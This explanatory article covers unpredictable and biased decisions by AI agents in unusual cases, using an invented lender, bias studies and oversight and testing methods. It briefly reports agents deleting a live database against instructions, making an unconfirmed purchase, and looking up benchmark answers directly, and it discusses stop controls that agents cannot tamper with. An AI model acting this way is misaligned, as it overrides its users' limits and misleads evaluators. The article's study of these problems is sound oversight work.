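# Unpredictable and biased decisions by AI agents in unusual cases, and the human oversight meant to catch them

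## What edge cases, bias and human intervention mean for AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, taking actions such as approving requests, moving money, ranking job applicants or changing records. Much of this work is routine, but in unusual cases the same agent may reach different decisions on identical facts, or treat some people worse than others for no good reason. Organisations that use agents generally rely on people to deal with these problems. Human intervention means a person checking, changing, stopping or reversing what an agent does, and human oversight is the standing arrangement that makes this possible.

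### From answering to acting

Definitions of an AI agent vary. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. While a chatbot takes a question and returns text, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates this with an agent asked to file the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps, reads each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim. Then the expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The plan did not cover this, and the agent has no information about the cap. It can stop and ask whether to look up the company's expense policy, or it can guess and continue.

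An AI agent can act on its own wrong answer, for example by making a payment, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it. The agent may also base its next ten steps on the error. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, describes a supply-chain agent that makes up an inventory figure early on and then orders far too much or too little stock as a result. Small error rates add up quickly over many steps. If each of twenty steps succeeds 99% of the time, and the steps fail independently, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time. This figure is not a forecast, because real steps are not independent and an agent sometimes catches its own mistakes.

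Some actions are also hard to undo. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong hour, but it cannot take back an email sent to a customer, and a signed contract is binding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from 2025. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Irreversible actions appear to be a small part of what agents do. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from its customers, Anthropic classed 0.8% as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each call in isolation, so the results could not show harm that builds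 up over a sequence of calls.

How much damage an agent can do depends on its action-space and its autonomy, which IMDA treats separately. Action-space is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is how freely it chooses its own steps. A highly autonomous agent with read-only access cannot alter records, but an agent that follows a strict script and can write to the payments system can do harm thousands of times if the script is wrong.

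### An invented lender

Suppose a lender uses an agent to decide borrowers' requests to defer a loan payment. This example and its figures are invented. The agent reads the borrower's message, looks up the account, applies the lender's policy, grants or refuses the request, updates the payment schedule and sends a letter. It handles 10,000 requests a month. An error is a decision that isn't supported by the lender's policy when the policy is applied correctly to the full facts.

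| Requests | Number a month | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,700 | 1% | 97 |
| Unusual | 300 | 15% | 45 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.42% | 142 |

The agent is right 98.6% of the time, but unusual requests, which make up 3% of the total, produce about 32% of its errors. A borrower who sends an unusual request is fifteen times as likely to get a wrong decision as one who sends an ordinary request. Ordinary requests still account for most of the errors, 97 of 142, because there are so many more of them. A manager who sees only the overall accuracy will probably be content and miss the higher error rate on unusual requests.

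### Edge cases, unpredictability and bias

The lender's 300 unusual requests are edge cases, which the agent's training, instructions and tests hardly cover because they are rare or combine ordinary features in a rare way. The combinations are harder to handle. Many borrowers do seasonal work, many have a joint loan, some have recently lost a spouse and some have deferred a payment before. A borrower to whom all four apply may be the only one that month, and the policy may not cover how its rules for each situation fit together.

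Whether a case is an edge case for an agent depends on what the agent was prepared for, so it can be one even if people find it ordinary. The recruitment software company X0PA, one of the firms whose practice IMDA describes, trains its users to watch for agents that misread non-standard career paths or give less confident assessments of candidates they have little data on. Such career paths are familiar to an experienced recruiter, who has met hundreds of people who took five years off or changed trades.

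Engineers have a related idea called the operating envelope, which is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions for which somebody has evidence that a system works. Edge cases lie near the border of the envelope or beyond it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means little without a stated envelope, a definition of failure and evidence for both. They would also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. The lender's agent, as set up here, never does this and decides all 10,000 requests itself.

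Unpredictability differs from inaccuracy: it means that nobody can tell beforehand whether the agent will fail, or how. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an accuracy score cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same identifiable tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. If an agent always fails on joint loans, a lender can send those to staff, but if it fails at random, the lender cannot tell which loans to send. Better models have not solved the problem. No combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report.

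An agent is biased if it systematically treats people or options differently in ways the merits of the case do not justify. IMDA mentions hiring decisions, grant payments and the choice of suppliers as examples. If the lender's policy allows two deferrals a year, the agent can refuse a third without being biased, but it is biased if it refuses people with foreign-sounding names more often on the same facts.

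Errors in unusual cases can also fall more heavily on one group without any cue of that sort. Suppose recent immigrants, who tend to have short credit histories, send a large share of the lender's unusual requests. They would then bear a large share of the errors, even if the agent has no information about where anyone was born and has the same 15% error rate on every group's unusual requests. A lender that checked only for prejudice against names would miss this.

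### Random and systematic error

Suppose the lender runs the month's 300 unusual requests through the agent again, with nothing changed. The agent's 15% error rate may be systematic error, in which case the same 45 requests go wrong every time because the agent misreads one clause of the policy. It may instead be random error, where each request has a 15% chance of going wrong on any run, and the rerun produces about 45 errors, mostly for different borrowers.

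Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the two with a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

In this formula, bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of individual answers around that average. Bias in this sense need not involve treating people unequally, so "systematic error" is a safer name. If a yes-or-no decision is wrong with probability p, the squared-error version of the formula splits the total error, p, into a systematic part, p², and a random part, p(1 − p). A request that fails on every run has p = 1, so its error is entirely systematic. At p = 0.15, the systematic part is 0.0225 and the random part is 0.1275, so 85% of the error is random.

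Repetition reduces random error. If the lender's agent considered each request five times and went with the majority, and if the runs were independent, a 15% chance of error would fall to under 3%, and the 45 errors to about 8. But if the errors came from the misread clause, the agent would return the same wrong answer all five times. All 45 errors would remain, and the agreement between runs would make them look more trustworthy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged repeated answers to science questions from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, the variance shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

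They add that averaging is impractical once an agent acts in the world, because the state of the world can rarely be reset between attempts. That seems right for a long chain of actions in which each one changes the conditions for the next. But averaging is still practical for the lender, whose agent can work out a decision five times before it changes the payment schedule. If the runs disagree, that is a reason to bring in a person.

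Finding a systematic error requires someone who can work out the right answer independently, or who compares many decisions and notices a pattern. A corrected instruction may then prevent the error in every similar case in future, and the lender can reconsider the borrowers it has already refused.

Whether errors are mostly random or mostly consistent depends on the task. Across exam questions, coding tasks and safety questions, Hägele and colleagues found that the random share of the error rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Within one model family, larger models erred more consistently on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share held steady or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The study didn't include loan decisions, and its models date from 2025. Still, it gives some reason to expect random errors as well as consistent ones in long, awkward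 cases.

An AI agent's random errors can produce bias. If they affect one group three times as often as another, the difference between the groups is systematic even though no single error is. Rerunning one borrower's request will not reveal this difference, and a majority vote across repeated runs may reduce it without eliminating it.

### Where a person can step in

A person can intervene by approving an action before the agent takes it, monitoring the agent while it works, reviewing its decisions afterwards, or hearing an appeal from someone affected by a decision.

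Requiring approval lets a person stop a bad decision before there is anything to undo. A loan officer sees the proposed refusal, and no letter goes out until she agrees. But the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) states that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out longer and more complex chains of them. One way to reduce the number of requests is to approve a whole plan at the start, as users of Anthropic's coding agent can. Anthropic reports that people tend to prefer judging the overall strategy to judging each step. However, a plan relies on what the agent knew when it drew it up, and the hotel bill over the cap turned up after the planning was done. Approving a plan therefore gives weak protection against edge cases unless the agent also stops when it meets something new.

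Monitoring lets the agent act freely while a person watches and can pause, redirect or stop it. Users of that coding agent tend to move towards monitoring as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These people are at their own screens, watching work they asked for and understand. Someone at a lender watching an agent settle a deferral request in seconds has far less time and context to judge its work, and the letter may go out before they can stop it.

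Stopping an agent and reversing its actions are separate abilities, and an organisation can easily have only one of them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute asks for both, with the stop mechanism kept outside the agent's own reasoning so that the agent cannot tamper with it. It also cites a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into sets that someone can reverse as a unit. For the lender, that would mean restoring the old payment schedule, cancelling any late fee and withdrawing the letter together. If a credit bureau has already received a report of the missed payment, reversing the actions in the lender's own systems will not retract that report.

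Review afterwards suits reversible actions. The software company Dayos, another of the firms in IMDA's guidance, lets an agent close about 60% of its internal IT tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a cross-section of them biweekly. An error in one of these tickets can go unnoticed until the audit and do little lasting harm. But a borrower whom an agent wrongly refused might miss a payment in that time. Unlike approval, review lets people compare many decisions side by side, which is how systematic errors and bias show up.

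Unlike other forms of human oversight, an appeal is started by the borrower, who may know things that aren't in the file, for instance that the "second" deferral on her record was the bank's own mistake. This makes appeals valuable in edge cases, where the missing fact is often the one that matters. But appeals are a poor way to detect errors overall, because people can contest only decisions they have heard about and have some reason to doubt, and many won't have the time or confidence. Borrowers also rarely appeal against a deferral granted in error, even when it will cost them more in interest.

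Organisations usually combine these. In Anthropic's sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to come from agents with a human in the loop in some way. That human could be an officer who reads every file or a user who clicks "yes" forty times an hour, and the figure doesn't measure whether they would have noticed an error.

### Three parts of accountability

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or organisation to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. To explain a refused deferral, the lender needs a record of what the agent looked up, which rule it applied and what it did next. The agent's own account of its reasoning is not enough, since IMDA warns that such accounts may not match what produced the action. To correct the refusal, someone needs the authority and technical means to change the schedule, and must be willing to look for other borrowers with the same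 problem. Bearing the consequences means paying for the refund and compensation, and accepting any penalty.

These abilities often belong to different parties. The developer that built the model may be best placed to explain a strange output but has no access to the loan book. The Singapore AI Safety Institute assigns the job of reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment where it runs. That may be the lender that deployed the agent, a platform provider, or both. The loan officer who clicked "approve" may be able to do none of the three, even though her name is on the record. If nobody has agreed to bear the cost, it falls on the borrower by default.

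Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think agents make all this harder for three reasons: no single actor controls the whole chain of causes, agents act faster than people can intercept them, and existing law and ethical norms leave gaps. They also object to the word "autonomous", because a company that blames a failure on the system's autonomous behaviour draws attention away from the people who set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the deployment. That objection is slightly at odds with their image of a vacuum. If people made each of those choices, a failure has too many candidates for blame rather than none, and the lender can settle much of this beforehand by writing down who will explain a failure, who will correct it and who will pay.

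## Why agents go wrong in unusual cases

A lender that has to explain a wrong refusal and prevent the next one needs to know what caused it, because different causes need different remedies. A clearer policy helps if the agent was filling a gap in its instructions, but it won't remove an association between surnames and creditworthiness that the model learned in training. A single wrong refusal can also have several causes.

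### Rare combinations in the training data

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents and adjusting its internal weights after each error. A pattern that occurs millions of times shapes those weights far more than one that occurs ten times, which barely affects them. Developers then train the model further on good answers and completed tasks, most of which probably come from ordinary cases too.

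In the case of the recently widowed seasonal worker with a joint loan and an earlier deferral, the training data surely contain plenty of text about each fact. They may contain almost nothing about how the facts interact, for instance whether a deferral that the dead spouse requested counts against the survivor. The model still produces an answer, which may follow the nearest common pattern, in which a borrower has used up the year's deferrals and the lender refuses another. That answer will read as fluently as any other, because fluency depends on general patterns of language, which the training data cover well.

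More data can't close this gap completely. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a borrower allow more than a million combinations. The lender handles 120,000 requests a year, which would cover only about 11% of those combinations even if every request were different. Models generalise to combinations that their training never covered, and the lender's agent gets 85% of unusual requests right, but nobody can list beforehand which combinations it will get wrong.

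### Instructions that leave the case open

The lender's limit of two deferrals a year doesn't address deferrals recorded by mistake, because nobody thought of them when writing the policy. A loan officer who came across one would probably ask a colleague. An agent instructed to grant or refuse each request may instead decide for itself whether the mistaken deferral counts toward the limit, and it may decide differently next week.

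An experiment in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what happens when instructions require a choice but give no basis for making it. The researchers wrote 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications who differed only in characteristics such as race, gender or class. In the hiring and housing scenarios, the prompt told the model to select one person. Some of the six models often declined. GPT-5.5 treated the candidates equally in 56% of the hiring scenarios despite the instruction, while GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, did so in only 3%. When the models did choose, the order of the two candidates strongly affected the result.

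So the same gap in an instruction can lead one model to stop and another to make an arbitrary choice. If a lender changes its model, the agent might handle gaps in the same policy quite differently.

### Randomness, including at temperature zero

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text, or tokens. For each position it computes a score for every possible token, and software turns the scores into probabilities:

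pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a lower-scoring token. Suppose the choice is between "approve" and "refuse". In an ordinary request, the scores might differ by 5, which at T = 1 gives the higher-scoring word a probability of 99.3%. In an unusual request with facts that support both answers, the scores might differ by 0.2, which gives probabilities of 55% and 45%. Two runs of that request would give different answers about half the time.

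Runs can differ even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the token with the highest score. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A data centre processes many customers' requests together and may arrange the sums differently each time. The resulting tiny changes in the scores have no effect when one token leads by 5, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. Everything the agent writes afterwards then builds on the changed token. If that token is part of a search query, the agent may also retrieve a different document.

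The variation at temperature zero is often small. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found very little when they repeated a sample of their résumé-screening runs. But Bhargava and colleagues ran every scenario three times, partly to account for this variation. They also could not set the temperature of GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's interface for that model does not accept the setting, so a deployer may have no way to switch sampling off.

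Perfect repeatability wouldn't make an agent predictable. If a request is a close call, the decision may change when the borrower words one sentence differently. Bhargava and colleagues also asked models to predict who would get an outcome in the real world, and compared these predictions with the models' own decisions. In a simplified version of the test, GPT-OSS 120B treated the two people equally 51 percentage points more often when deciding than when predicting. After the researchers removed "likely" from the prediction question, which still began "In the real world", the difference fell to 6 points.

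### Small errors over long tasks

An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right has an 82% chance of completing twenty steps without error and about a 60% chance of completing fifty (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). Both figures assume that errors in different steps are independent.

Without that assumption, an average success rate of 99% per step is compatible with anything from 50% to 99% for a whole 50-step task. The rate is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs, for example because the agent misread the policy at the start and every later step relied on that misreading. It is 50% if no run contains more than one error. Clustering therefore raises the overall success rate but makes outcomes worse for the people in the cluster. If the cluster consists of unusual requests, a lender could report 99% success while nearly every borrower with a joint loan and a recent bereavement got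 a wrong decision.

An agent can also correct its own mistakes. If it corrected four out of five before they did any harm, the failure rate per step would drop to 0.2% and the success rate for 50 steps would rise to about 90%. Self-correction probably works less well in edge cases. An agent can notice that a payment schedule doesn't add up, but if the policy has no rule for the case, the agent has nothing to check its decision against.

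Hägele and colleagues argue that random variation accumulates over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. They observed this in a toy problem but did not test it in working agents. In the toy problem, they trained small models to imitate, step by step, a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical surface. When the models then worked from their own previous steps, the random share of their error kept rising. The smallest models eventually could no longer follow the procedure and stopped making progress.

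Their results on real tasks support the same conclusion. For each question or coding task, they split a model's runs at the median length. The errors in the longer runs were considerably more random, although the average success rate was similar. Since this compares runs of the same task, the task's difficulty can't explain the difference. Length may not be the cause, though, because an agent that has gone wrong may take more steps as a result. Either way, a run much longer than usual for its type of request may be worth checking.

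### Names and social markers

A model that learns to predict text also learns which names tend to appear near which jobs, places and judgements. These associations can affect a decision even if no one wrote a rule about names.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested for racial and gender bias in three embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. They put first names typical of Black or White men or women on 554 résumés, all with the surname Williams, and shortlisted the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names did better than Black men's names in every comparison between the two.

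That finding no longer holds for many models that people use to make decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models decide whether to offer a phone interview to 24,024 pairs of applicants with identical records but different names. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Models from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or were biased in the other direction, favouring Black names by up to 3.01 points. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while later models favoured women by up to 5.80 points or showed no gap. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to remove one bias first overcorrected and then came closer to neutrality, though they could not observe the training.

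An applicant's name could change the decision much more often than the average gap between the groups suggests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.01-point gap, gave different answers to the two applicants in 3,643 pairs (15%). Most of these differences cancelled out in the average because some favoured the applicant with the White name and others the applicant with the Black name. A little of the 15% may be computational noise, which the researchers don't allow for because they treat temperature-zero decisions as exactly repeatable.

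The result also depends on what the agent has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary for each. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and wording. For example, men were "decisive" and women "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect, and the wording accounted for the rest. GPT-4o-mini, playing a recruiter, estimated $899 more for the men. But none of the models from 2024 or later that Gao and colleagues tested on gender significantly favoured men for interviews, so an employer that checked only who gets an interview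 could miss a gap in pay.

The result of a bias test can depend on how the prompt conveys the user's race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares tests that use names, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, some of these signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others led to less favourable ones, although the prompts were otherwise identical.

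Removing names from résumés doesn't remove other markers of ethnicity and gender. Tan and colleagues wrote 100 résumés without names for real job advertisements in Singapore. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, making 4,100 versions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but it needed more clues to identify gender. Its F1 score for gender, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.474 with languages only, 0.774 with activities added and 0.980 with everything included.

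Eighteen models then judged the résumés, either in pairs or one at a time. Résumés with markers of Chinese men ranked highest on average, while Indian candidates came last in the paired comparisons and Malay women in the individual scores. The gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points. A robotics club might signal a useful skill as well as gender, so the researchers also ran a test with four models in which only the stated language differed. The version with a Chinese language won most often in all four. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict reduced the gaps in some models and widened them in others.

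The researchers chose stereotypical markers and put several in each résumé. They measured how models can respond to such clues, and the gaps in real hiring may well be smaller.

### The option listed first

When Bhargava and colleagues first ran their hiring scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to favour the candidate from the historically advantaged group, who always came first in the prompt. They reversed the order to see whether the group or the position explained the preference.

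They scored each model's choices from +1, if it always picked the advantaged candidate, to −1, if it always picked the other one, leaving out the cases where it treated the two equally. With a as the score when the advantaged candidate comes first and b as the score when that candidate comes second, the two effects are:

group effect = (a + b) / 2

position effect = (a − b) / 2

Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in the original order and −0.91 in the reversed order, which gives a position effect of about +0.80 and a group effect of about −0.11. The model strongly favoured whichever candidate came first and slightly favoured the disadvantaged candidate. An auditor who used only the original order would have wrongly concluded that it favoured the advantaged candidate. Across the six models, the position effect in hiring ranged from +0.42 to +0.80 and the group effect from −0.11 to −0.58.

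These candidates were equally qualified, and the prompt told the model to pick one. The effect of position is probably smaller when one candidate is clearly better. It was also much smaller in education, at most +0.20, where nearly all the scenarios let the model decide about each person separately. But shortlisting often involves choosing between similarly qualified candidates, and the order of a list is rarely random. If an agent receives applicants alphabetically, a preference for the top of the list favours surnames that begin with A or B. These surnames are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so the preference could produce a systematic difference between groups.

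### Assigned personas

Many deployers tell a model to play a role, such as an experienced loan officer. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested whether roles unrelated to a task affect how well an agent performs it. They gave three models 23 personas defined by gender, race or origin, religion or profession, and had the models do household tasks in a simulated home, shop online, play a card game, run operating-system commands and query databases.

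The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 71.2 without a persona to 45.0 with the persona of someone "from Africa". But the direction of the effects varied between models. A White persona raised DeepSeek-V3's score in the card game to 77.0 and lowered Qwen3-235B's, another Chinese model, from 61.7 to 37.9. Scores for database queries and operating-system commands mostly changed by a few points.

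It isn't clear how much of this is bias. The researchers report no repeated runs without a persona, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance. The runs with a persona also began with an extra exchange that the other runs lacked. Both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B scored lower in the card game with each of the six race and origin personas, as one would expect if the extra exchange itself caused part of the drop. A neutral persona would have helped separate the effect of the exchange from that of the identity. The study is better evidence that irrelevant instructions can disturb an agent than that a particular identity makes it perform worse.

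*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that personas bring stereotypes into decisions. The researchers used a US government survey of how people spend their time to generate everyday choices between two reasonable actions, such as booking childcare through a website or texting the provider. GPT-5.4 then made each choice as 20 different characters from each racial, gender or political group. They collected 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly.

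Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Only a quarter of very conservative characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. In nearly half of the scenarios, at least one group was unanimous, even though its 20 characters had different backgrounds and personalities. When the researchers repeated 306 scenarios with other models, the groups came out in the same order in 92.8% of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% with Qwen3.8-Max, so the associations aren't limited to one model.

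The 506 scenarios don't show how common such gaps are, because the researchers looked for gaps, discarded scenarios without one and let the model try again up to three times. They also didn't test agents working for real users. But the concern is reasonable, because a personal assistant that always texts the plumber for its Native American user, instead of requesting a written estimate, leaves that user with less evidence in a later dispute. People may not notice such gaps, either. Some of the 500 participants who reviewed these cases dismissed a difference because it matched their own idea of the group.

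### Thin files and small groups

There is a statistical reason to expect more bias when a file contains little information. Someone who wants the most accurate estimate of a person's ability from limited evidence can combine that evidence with the average for the person's group:

estimate = w × (evidence in the file) + (1 − w) × (group average)

The weight w given to a person's own file grows with the amount of evidence in it. If two groups' averages differ by one point and w is 0.9, two people with identical files, one from each group, get estimates 0.1 points apart. If the files are thin and w is 0.6, the difference is 0.4 points. Training a language model to predict text rewards similar behaviour, though the model does not explicitly carry out this calculation.

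Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, tested this idea by having six recent models, including GPT-5.2, advise on fictional school students. The descriptions ranged from a bare label such as "a low-income student" to exact grades and attendance, and the models answered on a four-point scale. On average, adding a group label shifted the answer by 0.19 points when the description was vague and by 0.07 when it contained concrete figures. For social class labels, the shift fell from 0.31 with the label alone to 0.08 when the description included average grades and attendance. In advice on plans after graduation, models given only the label rated low-income students 0.59 points below an unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above.

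The older résumé study supports the argument less clearly. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a significant gender gap rose from 63% to 85.2%, entirely because female names won more often. The share with a significant racial gap barely changed, from 93.7% to 96.2%, and Black names won a third of the tests, up from 8.6%. Names mattered more when there was less information, but this didn't consistently hurt the groups that had fared worse with full résumés. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, presents the 22-point rise as an increase in bias generally, although it applies only to gender. Norton does usefully point out that people have short résumés when they are starting out, changing careers, or returning to work after caring for relatives or after prison.

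Adding information helps only if it bears on the decision. The hobbies and languages in Tan and colleagues' résumés gave the models more clues to ethnicity and gender. If the lender gave its agent a borrower's income for the past three years, the agent would probably rely less on group associations, but a chatty covering letter might make it rely on them more.

An atypical file can still be detailed. The seasonal worker's file, for example, may run to forty pages. The argument applies to her only if the agent gives unfamiliar facts so little weight that it decides as if the file contained little information. That is plausible, but the averages for vague and concrete descriptions don't test it.

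One result from Wilson and Caliskan suggests that members of small groups can themselves be edge cases. In their main test, the models favored White names, which were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large collection of text as the Black men's names, a ratio that roughly matches the US population. When they instead chose White names as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. In these models, at least part of the apparent preference for White names was a preference for common ones. A person with a rare name might be at a disadvantage whatever group the name suggests, and members of small minorities are more likely to have names that are rare in the training text.

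It is safer to conclude that an agent's treatment of a small group is harder to predict than that it is always worse. In the school study, the models treated students labelled as first-generation or from an immigrant family slightly better overall than unlabelled students. Treatment of a small group is also harder to observe. If a group sends three of the lender's 300 unusual requests each month, then at a 15% error rate the lender would see about five wrong decisions a year, and even ten could look like bad luck.

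### Will more capable models solve this?

More capable models make fewer errors, and some of the failures described here will become rare. It is unclear whether the remaining errors will be easier to deal with.

Hägele and colleagues found that larger models err more consistently on easy questions, but not on the hardest, by testing Qwen3, a family of models that differ mainly in size, up to 32 billion parameters. They grouped exam questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a measure of difficulty, and ran each question at least 30 times. Larger models did better in every group, and performance improved fastest with size on the hardest questions. On those questions, though, the random part of the error shrank more slowly than the systematic part and came to limit performance. Telling models to reason for longer improved their results and usually made the errors slightly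 less random, but this effect was small compared with the natural differences between long and short runs.

For the lender, this could mean fewer errors, but ones that are harder to anticipate. If a better model cut the errors on unusual requests from 45 a month to 9, borrowers would clearly benefit. But if most of the 45 had come from one misread clause and the remaining 9 were scattered at random, the lender would no longer have a recognisable group of requests to send to staff.

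The evidence for this is limited, because the trend on the hardest questions was noisy and current models are far more capable than the ones in the study. A question that was hard for a small Qwen3 model may be easy for a current one, in which case the results for easy questions would apply and the remaining errors would be more consistent. The study supports the modest claim that greater capability doesn't by itself remove random errors from tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

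Some well-known biases have faded in newer models, but less familiar ones have persisted. Tests of newer models no longer found a preference for White names, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on race or gender. Researchers have studied names in hiring for more than twenty years, so developers knew what to look for. However, Tan and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and its response to languages and hobbies, and all six of the recent models in the school study responded to group labels. Developers can train against a bias that somebody has measured, but most combinations of markers and decisions have never been tested.

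Organizations will also give better models harder work. A lender whose agent handles the bereaved seasonal worker's case correctly will be tempted to give it requests now reserved for staff, such as disputed debts or borrowers in several kinds of trouble at once. Some of these will be edge cases for the new model, and wrong decisions will often have more serious consequences.

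## Testing how predictably an agent behaves

A lender can learn a lot about how its agent handles unusual requests before the agent's decisions affect any borrower. It needs a set of unusual cases with known right answers, and a copy of its systems in which the agent can change payment schedules and send letters without affecting anyone. Staff run the cases under different conditions and record what the agent does.

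Rabanser and colleagues drew on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to develop a framework for such tests, which divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. Robustness is how well it copes with changes in wording, data formats or tools. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence predicts whether it will succeed. Safety, in their narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

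They define twelve measures across these dimensions, each scored from 0 to 1. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% could still get a high average.

### Collecting unusual cases

Testers can start by searching the lender's own logs for signs of unusual cases, such as a decision that staff later reversed, a borrower who wrote three times about the same request, or a run that took far more steps than usual. Complaints and appeals add facts that never reached the file, such as the bank's mistake in recording the deferral. Experienced loan officers can supply cases that haven't happened yet, for example by combining awkward features that have so far appeared separately.

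Someone then has to decide the right answer to each case. If two senior officers disagree about the widowed seasonal worker, the policy has a gap, and the lender should either close it or record that the agent should ask a person. Errors in the answer key distort the results. τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, has 50 airline tasks, and other researchers found errors in 24 of them. With those 24 included, agents looked less accurate and more overconfident, because an agent that was confident and right could still be marked wrong.

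The agent must not be able to find the answers. An old loan file may contain the eventual decision or a colleague's note about it. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the same study, describes this problem with GAIA, a test of general research tasks. Agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that hosted them. The researchers have since blocked access to both.

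A good test case also requires the agent to find out facts for itself. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe 507 tasks they wrote in areas such as retail, travel and car insurance. Each has starting records, a policy and a simulated customer who reveals some facts only if the agent asks. An attempt succeeds only if the final records are right and the agent has changed nothing else. The lender could write a test case in which the borrower mentions a bereavement only when asked. An agent that never asks would probably fail it.

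Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on Chinese chess, and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 22.1% of the time across all 119 positions. When the study recalculated this rate from random sets of ten positions, the result usually fell between 3.3% and 43.3%. With 100 cases and a true success rate of 85%, the lender's estimate would usually be within about 7 percentage points of the true rate.

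The lender also needs a random sample of real requests to estimate how many errors to expect each month. It can't estimate this from hand-picked cases, even a large set of them, because staff chose them for being difficult.

### Running each case several times

A single run can't separate random error from systematic error, so Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs that succeed, then for each task:

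outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), a rescaled version of the random part of the error, p(1 − p). An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

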